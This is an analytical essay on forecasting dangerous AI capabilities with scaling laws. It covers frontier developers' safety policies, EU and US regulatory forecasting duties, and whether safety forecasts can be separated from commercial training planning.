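|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | Three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
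| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | Three months of progress in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | Six months of fine-tuning and better elicitation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | A planned release, or a forecast of severe risk during development |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | A report every three to six months, or a significantly more capable or riskier model |

If effective compute rose a hundredfold, OpenAI's original rule would have required six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. Testing after smaller increases in compute makes it less likely that an ability will appear unnoticed between tests, but each round takes staff time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company doubled the maximum time between tests because testing every three months had left too little time to do the tests thoroughly or improve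 them.

Google DeepMind described its multiples as an aim. It planned to design "early warning evaluations" that a model would pass before reaching a dangerous level, leaving a safety buffer until the next round of tests. A later version of its Frontier Safety Framework has no fixed multiple. Instead, the company intends to regularly test its most powerful models and any that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. Where appropriate, it will also assess the likelihood of such capabilities before and during training, but it does not say what it would do with the result.

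Google DeepMind (2025) updated its announcement of the framework in April 2026 to introduce "tracked capability levels", which are meant to help it notice less extreme risks sooner. Anthropic had used a similar early checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, which it expected its models to reach before they could automate AI research. Lower thresholds like these can give advance warning without a scaling law, because the developer only has to test models it already has. But knowing how much time is left after a model passes the lower threshold still requires a forecast of when a model will pass the higher one.

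### A safety buffer that Anthropic couldn't predict

Anthropic's original policy depended on such a forecast. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training before a model's capabilities outstripped the company's security. Its tests were meant to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. With tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, Anthropic should have received the warning in time, with some margin for error.

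To show that the buffer was large enough, Anthropic had to predict what a model could do with six times the effective compute. After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to make this prediction. Its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it had used observations and rough estimates. It judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

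Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in October 2024. It said a buffer was still a worthwhile goal, but that the science of testing was not mature enough to set its size. Anthropic could use scaling laws to schedule its tests but could not reliably predict the results, which is unusually direct evidence that forecasting a model's loss is not enough to forecast its danger.

Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal forecasts from its staff of how much test results would improve before the next round of tests. It hoped to make these forecasts good enough to rely on for judgements about risk. If a model was just below a dangerous level, the official in charge of the policy could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready. A forecast could therefore have changed a training run directly, though the official was not required to use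 this power.

Under another rule, if Anthropic had a model that needed stronger security than the company could yet provide, it would not train a second model of equal or greater capability, defined as having at least as much effective compute. It would monitor any other model during training and pause if that model reached the first one's effective compute.

A half-trained model performs worse than it will after the final phase of training, when the learning rate falls. Unless Anthropic allowed for this when applying the rule, it might pause too late.

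### Forecasts in Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July and appears to be the one in force in December. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither the reports nor the analyses require the company to calculate effective compute.

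The policy still uses forecasts in its threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving at twice their normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic's example of a normal year is a threefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms, which multiply to ninefold progress. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or 81-fold. This measure is very close to effective compute, but Anthropic now uses it to track the pace of the whole company's progress.

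If Anthropic's next Risk Report covers a model that crosses that threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer has to assess the full report. Anthropic has also promised to delay development if it has built such a model or "will imminently develop" one, has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

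Anthropic would therefore need to forecast both its own next model and its competitors' models. Competitors' models are much harder to forecast, because companies rarely disclose their training compute, let alone the results of their small models. Clear evidence about what competitors will build may therefore be difficult to find. The promise stops applying if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

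The earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were stricter. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewritten policy by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original commitment to pause development if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It can still pause whenever it chooses, but the policy no longer requires it to pause when it forecasts that its next model will be dangerous, unless conditions involving its competitors are also met.

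### The EU's forecasting duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers to act on predictions of training compute. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will.

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. That would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company knows before training starts that the model will pass the threshold. The calculation is easy and reliable because the company controls both numbers, but it gives the Commission little idea of what the model will be able to do.

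Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c) of the code's safety and security chapter, each company is to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A developer whose highest-risk model is in the second tier for cyberattacks might estimate an 80% chance of reaching the third between March and December 2027.

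This is the closest any of these rules comes to a general duty to forecast dangerous capabilities. A company that has signed the code can't avoid giving an estimate just by saying that the question is too hard. But an early forecast date does not trigger any particular action. Companies have to describe the safeguards they will need once a model reaches each tier, but they don't have to have those safeguards ready by the forecast date. The code also doesn't require a scaling law, so a company could base its estimate on past releases or expert opinion.

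Measure 3.1, which is weaker, calls for companies to gather information about risks by means other than testing the model. It lists forecasts of general trends, such as algorithmic efficiency and compute use, as one possible method. OpenAI's description of this work mentions literature reviews, market analyses and expert advice, but not trend forecasts.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of the full framework that the code requires. The summary doesn't include an estimate of when a model will reach a new tier, though the full version may. Without published estimates, outsiders can't check whether the company tends to predict that dangerous capabilities will arrive later than they do.

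Companies have a commercial reason to keep these dates private, since they could reveal when a much better model is coming. The code lets companies take account of combined forecasts made with other developers, and a taskforce meeting on 27 March 2026 considered pooled, anonymised forecasts from the industry. These could help the Commission judge when some company will reach a new tier, but they would be less useful for deciding what any one company should do. If one developer expects to reach the next tier in three months and four others expect to take two years, the median forecast is two years, but the first developer needs to finish its security work within three months.

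### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they assess whether a model has reached them, but they don't have to predict when a future model will do so.

As in the EU, the law applies to planned compute as well as compute already used. It covers developers that have begun training a model and have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the compute for later fine-tuning. A company can therefore come under the law because of its training plan, before the model is finished.

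New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and does not appear to include a duty to forecast capabilities either. GovAI notes that companies' safety frameworks were a foundation for both state laws and for the EU's rules. This may help explain why the laws require so little forecasting, since companies were already removing the parts of their frameworks that depended most on it by the time legislators acted.

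### Has a forecast ever changed a training run for safety reasons?

No developer appears to have published a clear case in which a forecast from smaller models led it to delay, shrink or cancel a training run because of the harm the model could do.

The delay to GPT-6 Astra over its cyber capabilities comes closest to a case where a forecast made before training delayed a model. But OpenAI judged only after training had begun that the model might be dangerous, and it has not said that a scaling law or any other such forecast played a part.

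Forecasts have had a clearer effect on safeguards. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach High capability in biology, and described the protections it was preparing. The next month it applied these protections to ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. The forecast gave OpenAI time to prepare, but OpenAI still trained and released the model.

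Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025. After tests of Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model had passed its threshold for help with weapons, so it released the model with stronger protections. In both cases, the companies acted on uncertainty about a model they had already trained, which is easier than acting on a prediction about an untrained model.

Planning forecasts have a much better record of changing training runs than safety forecasts do. DeepMind, for example, used one to choose Chinchilla's size. Planning forecasts are more accurate, which explains part of the difference, but incentives probably matter too. A company can use a planning forecast to get more for its money, while acting on a safety forecast may mean delaying a product because of harm that hasn't happened.

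A successful safety forecast may leave little trace, so the lack of published cases is not strong evidence that such forecasts are useless. If a company forecasts early enough that its next model will need better security, it can finish that work before training ends and release the model on time. Outsiders would need a dated record of what the company expected and what it did in response to distinguish it from a company that made no forecast.

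## Can the safety use be separated from the planning use?

The safety use can be only partly separated from the planning use. When a company forecasts a useful ability from its own small models, both its product team and its security team can use the forecast. The company can limit what competitors learn from the forecast, and can commit to safety measures before it knows the result. Some safety work, such as estimating how much harm a given test score implies, has little value for planning. The leading developers already have good planning tools, so better safety forecasts would probably speed them up only slightly.

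### One ladder, two uses

A safety team that wants to forecast a planned model's hacking score needs small models trained with the planned recipe, a measure that changes before the score does, and a curve it can extend from the small models to the planned one. To choose between two data sets, a planning team needs the same things for each. A better early measure of hacking ability therefore also gives developers a better way to choose training data for a model that hacks, or for one that repairs software.

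Recent papers present the two uses side by side. *Hinted Scaling Laws* suggests in a single sentence that better score forecasts could help both safety teams and developers who want to optimise a design for particular tasks. The paper also uses hints to rank seven models whose scores were all close to zero. With one attempt per problem, this method ranked the models about as accurately as five ordinary attempts on competition mathematics and six on Humanity's Last Exam.

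A developer could use the method to choose between training recipes more cheaply. If hints also work on safety tests, a safety team could save money too. One attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack test costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 for a leading model.

Patel and colleagues used one set of 80 statistics to forecast scores, choose training data and compare finished models. For the comparison, they ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on tests they hadn't used to build the ranking method. The correlation with the true order averaged 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Ranking the models by their loss on web text gave 0.36.

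However, the two teams don't always need the same kind of accuracy. An error that shifts every prediction by the same amount doesn't change the ranking of data sets, but it could make a safety team miss a threshold. Research that removes this error therefore helps with safety more than with choosing a recipe. It also helps a company decide whether to pay for a run at all, because that decision depends on the actual score.

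### A forecast of 40% and a danger threshold of 50%

Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will score 40% on a test of finding software flaws, and its security team considers 50% dangerous. How worried the team should be depends on how far off such forecasts usually are. In the hinted-scaling experiments, the median error was 21 percentage points for ordinary curves and 4.3 for hinted ones.

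If the errors follow a normal distribution centered on zero, half of them lie within 0.674 standard deviations of zero. The median error of 21 points with ordinary curves then implies a standard deviation of about 31 points (21/0.674), and the median error of 4.3 points with hinted curves implies about 6.4. The threshold is 10 points above the forecast, so the chance of crossing it is about 37% with ordinary curves (0.32 standard deviations away) and about 6% with hinted ones (1.57 standard deviations away).

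Now suppose the same score determines whether the model will sell. The run costs $100 million, and the model will earn $150 million if it scores above 30% and nothing otherwise.

| Median error of the forecast | Chance of a score above 50% (dangerous) | Chance of a score above 30% (sells) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 points | 37% | 63% | −$6 million |
| 4.3 points | 6% | 94% | $41 million |

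If the company used the less accurate method, it would expect to lose money and probably wouldn't start the run, but with the more accurate one it would go ahead. It needs a two-in-three chance of success to break even, which requires a forecast of about 43% with ordinary curves but only 33% with hinted ones.

In this example, greater accuracy removes both a reason for caution and a reason not to spend. If the forecast were 60%, the more accurate method would raise the chance of a dangerous score from 63% to 94%, giving the security team a much stronger case for finishing its work before the run ends. But it would also raise the chance of commercial success from 83% to almost 100%. When the dangerous ability is also the one that sells, a forecast that gives the company a clearer warning also gives it more reason to proceed.

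The normal distribution is a rough assumption. With a standard deviation of 31 points, it gives about a one-in-ten chance of a score below zero, which is impossible. If large errors are more common than it implies, 6% is too low. The two medians also come from tests of mathematics and expert knowledge, and errors on a hacking test could be larger.

### Forecasting only the hazards

Forecasting only hazards would not fully separate the two uses, because many hazardous abilities are also useful. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes many dangerous capabilities as dual use, and aims to block their misuse while keeping their benefits. For example, a model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for a paying customer that wants to fix them.

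Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely various safety properties track general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, using the weighted combination of 12 ordinary test scores that best captured the differences between the models. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on each safety measure, and did the same with training compute for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

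A positive number in the table means that models with more general capability or compute tended to do worse on safety.

| Safety problem | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge of biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Hazardous knowledge of chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
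| Giving in to jailbreaks written by people | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Giving in to jailbreaks found by an algorithm | 0.28 | 0.09 |

A forecast of hazardous biological knowledge is therefore close to a forecast of general ability. In contrast, a developer would learn little about how useful a model will be from a forecast of how easily jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its safety training, will work. But compute barely predicted how easily jailbreaks worked, so a developer would struggle to make that forecast by extending a curve. Among these models, the problems with the least planning value were also the hardest to predict with a scaling law. The 26 models came from companies with different approaches to safety training, so compute might be a better guide within one developer's ladder.

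Some hazards seem both predictable and of little commercial interest. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have posed the forecasting problem most explicitly for memorisation, where the question is whether a model will memorise a particular passage of its training data. If the passage is someone's medical record, the forecast can be used to warn of a privacy leak but hardly helps anyone choose a model size. Forecasts of rare harmful replies are similar, though they require a finished model.

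A developer can also separate the uses at the last step, where a test score becomes an estimate of harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a formula for this step:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is harmful uplift, meaning how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm. Each BM is a score on a familiar benchmark, and each β is a constant fitted to earlier experiments with people. Those experiments can take months, too long to repeat for every new model. Researchers would instead estimate uplift from benchmark scores, and run new experiments as spot checks or when the estimate passed a preset threshold.

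Suppose that, in earlier trials, each 10-point gain in a model's score on a test of laboratory methods let three more volunteers in every hundred complete a harmless substitute for a dangerous task. If the next version of the model gains 20 points, researchers would expect six more successes in every hundred. The planning team may already have forecast the 20-point gain. The safety forecast adds the conversion from points to successes, which has little commercial value.

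The formula is proposed for use on minor updates to existing models, and its constants may not hold for a very different model. Anyone using it before training would have to enter forecast scores, so errors in those forecasts would add to the formula's own. There may also be too few human trials to fit many constants, particularly if biological and cyber risks need different benchmarks, as the proposal suggests they might.

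### Leaving the forecasts to outsiders

Outsiders could make the forecasts from public models and trends over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a forecast is more credible when separate trends, such as compute growth and METR's time horizons, agree, and that disagreement between them is a sign of uncertainty.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on one scale. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the trend gives a score of around 4.4 units by October 2028, though that could be too high if compute growth slows.

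An engineer can't use this sort of trend to choose a learning rate or a data set, though it may help a company raise money, since investors like evidence of steady progress. But like other trends over time, it is little help in predicting whether one company's next model will be dangerous.

For the safety use, outsiders need more detailed methods, and developers can use those methods too. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, from Harvard and Stanford, studies public models but presents its curves as a way to budget compute. It also shows how to recover nearly the same curves with about 20% of the testing. The Stanford team that developed hinted scaling laws released its code and data. A developer can apply a published method to its own ladder of smaller models, and will probably get better forecasts than the university researchers did.

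In *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts rated areas of AI safety and security research from a list of 105. Work on forecasting new capabilities ranked first, though only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. One respondent worried that this research would also advance dual-use capabilities, which could cancel out the safety benefit. The respondent suggested funding independent researchers or academic laboratories to work with cutting-edge models.

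That would give outsiders better evidence and make them less dependent on companies' forecasts. Companies could still use the methods unless the researchers withheld some of their findings, which is hard to ask of academics who are expected to publish.

### Sealing predictions and keeping recipes private

A developer could give its predictions to a regulator, or seal them until after training, without revealing its recipe. Sealing is technically easy. The developer writes the forecast in a file, adds a long random string, and runs the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. It then publishes the code. Nobody can recover the forecast from the code, but when the developer later releases the file, anyone can run it through the same function and confirm that the forecast hasn't changed.

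The developer must also open every file, or it could seal ten forecasts and release only the three that came true. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* is a good small-scale example of full reporting. Its preregistered plan included conditions for abandoning parts of the work. Four of those conditions were met, and the paper reports all four, along with every failed prediction.

Sealed or confidential forecasts limit what competitors can learn. A rival who reads a forecast that a model has a 30% chance of passing a cyber threshold by June learns that a strong model may be coming, but not how to train one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but says that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

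Governments face the same problem when they cooperate on safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint research could advance capabilities worldwide, or help one country more than another.

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't judge the forecast before training, just as they couldn't check OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4. A reviewer would need the small models' results and tuning details, which would also be valuable to a competitor. If the forecast is sealed, outsiders can confirm that the developer was right only after training, which is too late to inform the decision about security.

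A regulator could check a developer's forecasting record without seeing its training recipes. Suppose a developer gives 40 separate events a 10% chance each. About four should happen, so if twelve do, its forecasts are probably too low. But a developer may make only a few forecasts about dangerous thresholds. With five forecasts at 10%, there is a 41% chance that at least one event happens even if the forecasts are sound, so one such event is only weak evidence that they are too low.

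Until a long record exists, someone outside the company has to inspect the ladder confidentially. Pooled forecasts, which an EU taskforce has considered, protect companies' plans better but don't show which company needs to act. Under any of these arrangements, a developer can still use its own forecast for planning.

### Committing before the forecast is known

A developer could instead accept that it will use the forecast for planning, and promise in advance to use it for safety too. For example, it might commit to finishing certain security work before training ends if the forecast chance of crossing a threshold is above 10%. Without a prior commitment, a company that has just learned a run will be profitable has a reason to decide the threshold was too strict.

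A rule's effect depends on its wording. In the earlier example, a rule that applied only when the forecast score was above 50% would require no precautions, even with a 37% chance of danger. A rule that applied when the chance of danger was at least 10% would cover any forecast score above about 10% with ordinary curves, or above about 42% with hinted ones. The company would then have to take precautions for nearly every model until its forecasts improved.

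This gives a company a financial reason to forecast dangerous abilities well, and it attaches a safety duty to the forecasts. But the company can use the same forecasts to plan its training runs better, so this doesn't separate the two uses.

The weakness is that the company makes the forecast that triggers its own duty. Many curves can fit the same ladder, and a company could choose one that gives a 9% chance. To prevent this, the company would have to fix both the method and the threshold in advance and let a reviewer see the calculation. The company could also abandon the commitment, as OpenAI did with most of the forecast triggers in its first safety framework. A legal duty would be harder to abandon, but lawmakers would first need a forecasting method reliable enough to write into a rule.

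### Aiming for an upper bound

Safety teams worry most about models that turn out more capable than expected, so they could forecast a score that the model is unlikely to exceed instead of the most likely score. This forecast is less useful for planning, because a model with an upper bound of 60% could still score 20%, and at that score the model in the example would earn nothing.

The curves in *Prescriptive Scaling* are bounds of this kind, and about 98% of models fall below them. The fitting procedure penalises each point of error about 49 times as heavily when a model scores above the curve as when it scores below, which pushes the curves up.

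But a bound is only useful if it is reasonably tight, which requires an accurate forecast. If the forecast score is 40%, the model has a 5% chance of scoring above 91% with ordinary curves, or above 50.5% with hinted ones. A bound of 91% would make almost any model look dangerous. To tighten it, the developer would need the same improvement in accuracy that helped its planners.

Planners can also use upper bounds, for example to set compute budgets. *Prescriptive Scaling* found that the best scores after post-training rose more consistently with compute than scores before post-training, which sometimes fell as compute increased. The upper bound may therefore be the better guide for a company confident in its post-training.

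A regulator could instead require that bounds hold as often as the company claims, without requiring them to be tight. If a company says that each model has a 5% chance of exceeding its bound, about one in twenty should do so. Ren and colleagues found that a similar distinction mattered when they measured models' confidence in their own answers. The Brier score, which combines accuracy with how well confidence matches results, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while a measure of the match alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

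Scoring forecasts this way would reward companies for admitting uncertainty. However, wide bounds would lead to precautions for many harmless models, so companies would still want to narrow their bounds.

### Should safety researchers avoid speeding up AI?

The dispute about forecasting is part of a broader argument over safety research that also makes AI more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call the gain in capability a capabilities externality. One of their examples is detecting unusual inputs. Generally better models tend to detect more of them, but developers would have built better models anyway, so safety researchers contribute more if they improve detection without raising general performance.

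Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how their work affects both safety and general capabilities, and to improve the balance between the two. They say more cautious researchers should try to avoid raising general capabilities at all. Hendrycks and Mazeika don't consider capabilities bad in themselves, since a more intelligent model may avoid some accidents and cause others.

Some researchers say they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of people already work on capabilities, so safety researchers can wait and use the results. Others want to build powerful AI first because they trust their own motives. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that a lasting lead is very doubtful, and that spending more on safety may reduce risk more than trying to be first.

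Applying their test to forecasting takes an extra step, because a forecasting method doesn't by itself change a model. A researcher could choose one recipe with the new method and another without it, spend the same total compute on each, and compare the finished models. A method that identifies good training data with 10,000 times less compute, as Patel's did, might do badly on this test, while a better estimate of harmful uplift would probably do well.

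Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked general capabilities and compute. They argue that researchers can't reliably predict which benchmarks will do this, so new safety benchmarks should report their correlation with capabilities. They would rather researchers worked on safety properties that don't improve automatically as models grow. Larger models have more hazardous knowledge, so by this reasoning it still deserves attention, even though forecasting it is also useful for planning.

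The opposing view is that safety research adds so little to AI progress that researchers should mostly choose projects for their safety value. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who expected incidental progress from safety research to be a small part of total AI progress. He was defending reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's replies guide its training. Anthropic defended the same technique in 2023, acknowledging its economic value but considering it real safety research because much of the company's later safety work depended on it.

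Christiano also thought that others would increasingly have developed the technique anyway. Conjecture, an AI safety company, replies that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard, and that few researchers work at the cutting edge of machine learning. A useful idea may therefore go unused for some time.

The history of forecasting gives this reply some support. Companies had strong financial reasons to use models that fail a test to predict how future models would score on it, but the most accurate public method came from a university in November 2026, almost seven years after OpenAI published its scaling laws. Companies may have had similar methods in private.

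*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development leaves researchers less time with AI systems at each level of capability, so they make less progress on safety before the next level arrives. The paper is about races between countries or companies, but its reasoning applies to any speed-up, even a small one.

Anthropic's example of a normal year is a ninefold increase in effective compute. At that rate, by a rough calculation, a new forecasting method that made everyone's compute go 5% further would let developers reach each level of effective compute about 8 days earlier (log 1.05 / log 9 ≈ 0.022 years). If it doubled their efficiency, they would get there almost four months earlier. A method that gave three months' warning of a dangerous capability would have to raise efficiency by about 73% before the lost time equalled the warning.

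This comparison overstates the value of a warning, because a speed-up takes time away from everyone working on safety, while a warning helps only if a developer acts on it. Developers have published little evidence that they act on forecasts made before training. On the other hand, a warning is especially valuable for work that can't be rushed. Experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated protecting model parameters from theft 4.5 out of 5 for importance but only 3.25 for how much $10 million could achieve in two years, though only four of them rated it.

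### Three meanings of "separable"

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "separable" to mean different things. They may mean that the two uses need different methods, that different people benefit from them, or that better safety forecasts would add little to AI progress today.

Safety forecasting and training planning use mostly the same methods for any ability that customers want. A safety team that forecasts hacking skills before training needs the planned recipe and a ladder of smaller models, and the developer can use any improvement in the forecast to choose a better recipe. The methods differ more for predicting memorisation, predicting rare harmful replies and estimating harm from test scores. Safety teams still need to forecast whether the next model will have a dangerous skill, and work on these three problems doesn't replace that forecast.

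The safety use can be partly separated from the planning use. A company that makes a forecast can always use it for planning, but secrecy can stop competitors from doing the same. The case for secrecy is strongest for training recipes, methods of drawing out dangerous abilities, and detailed results from small models. Reviewers most need to see this same information, so a company that withholds it from the public should show it to a reviewer it doesn't control. The company has a much weaker case for hiding the thresholds it chose, the probabilities it gave and how often it was wrong, especially after the model is released. The public needs these to judge whether the company's warnings are reliable, and a competitor can't use them to train a model.

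A new safety forecast probably adds little to planning at the leading companies today, because they can already forecast loss and compare recipes, and it helps only as far as it improves on those methods. This is a judgement, since nobody appears to have measured how much any forecasting method has sped up AI development. The effect could be larger for smaller developers, which can afford fewer failed runs and may have no good private methods. A general advance like hinted scaling laws could also have a larger effect than another forecast made with familiar tools. Researchers who develop a general method have more reason to measure its effect on recipe choice before publishing than researchers who only want to know whether the next model will cross a safety threshold.
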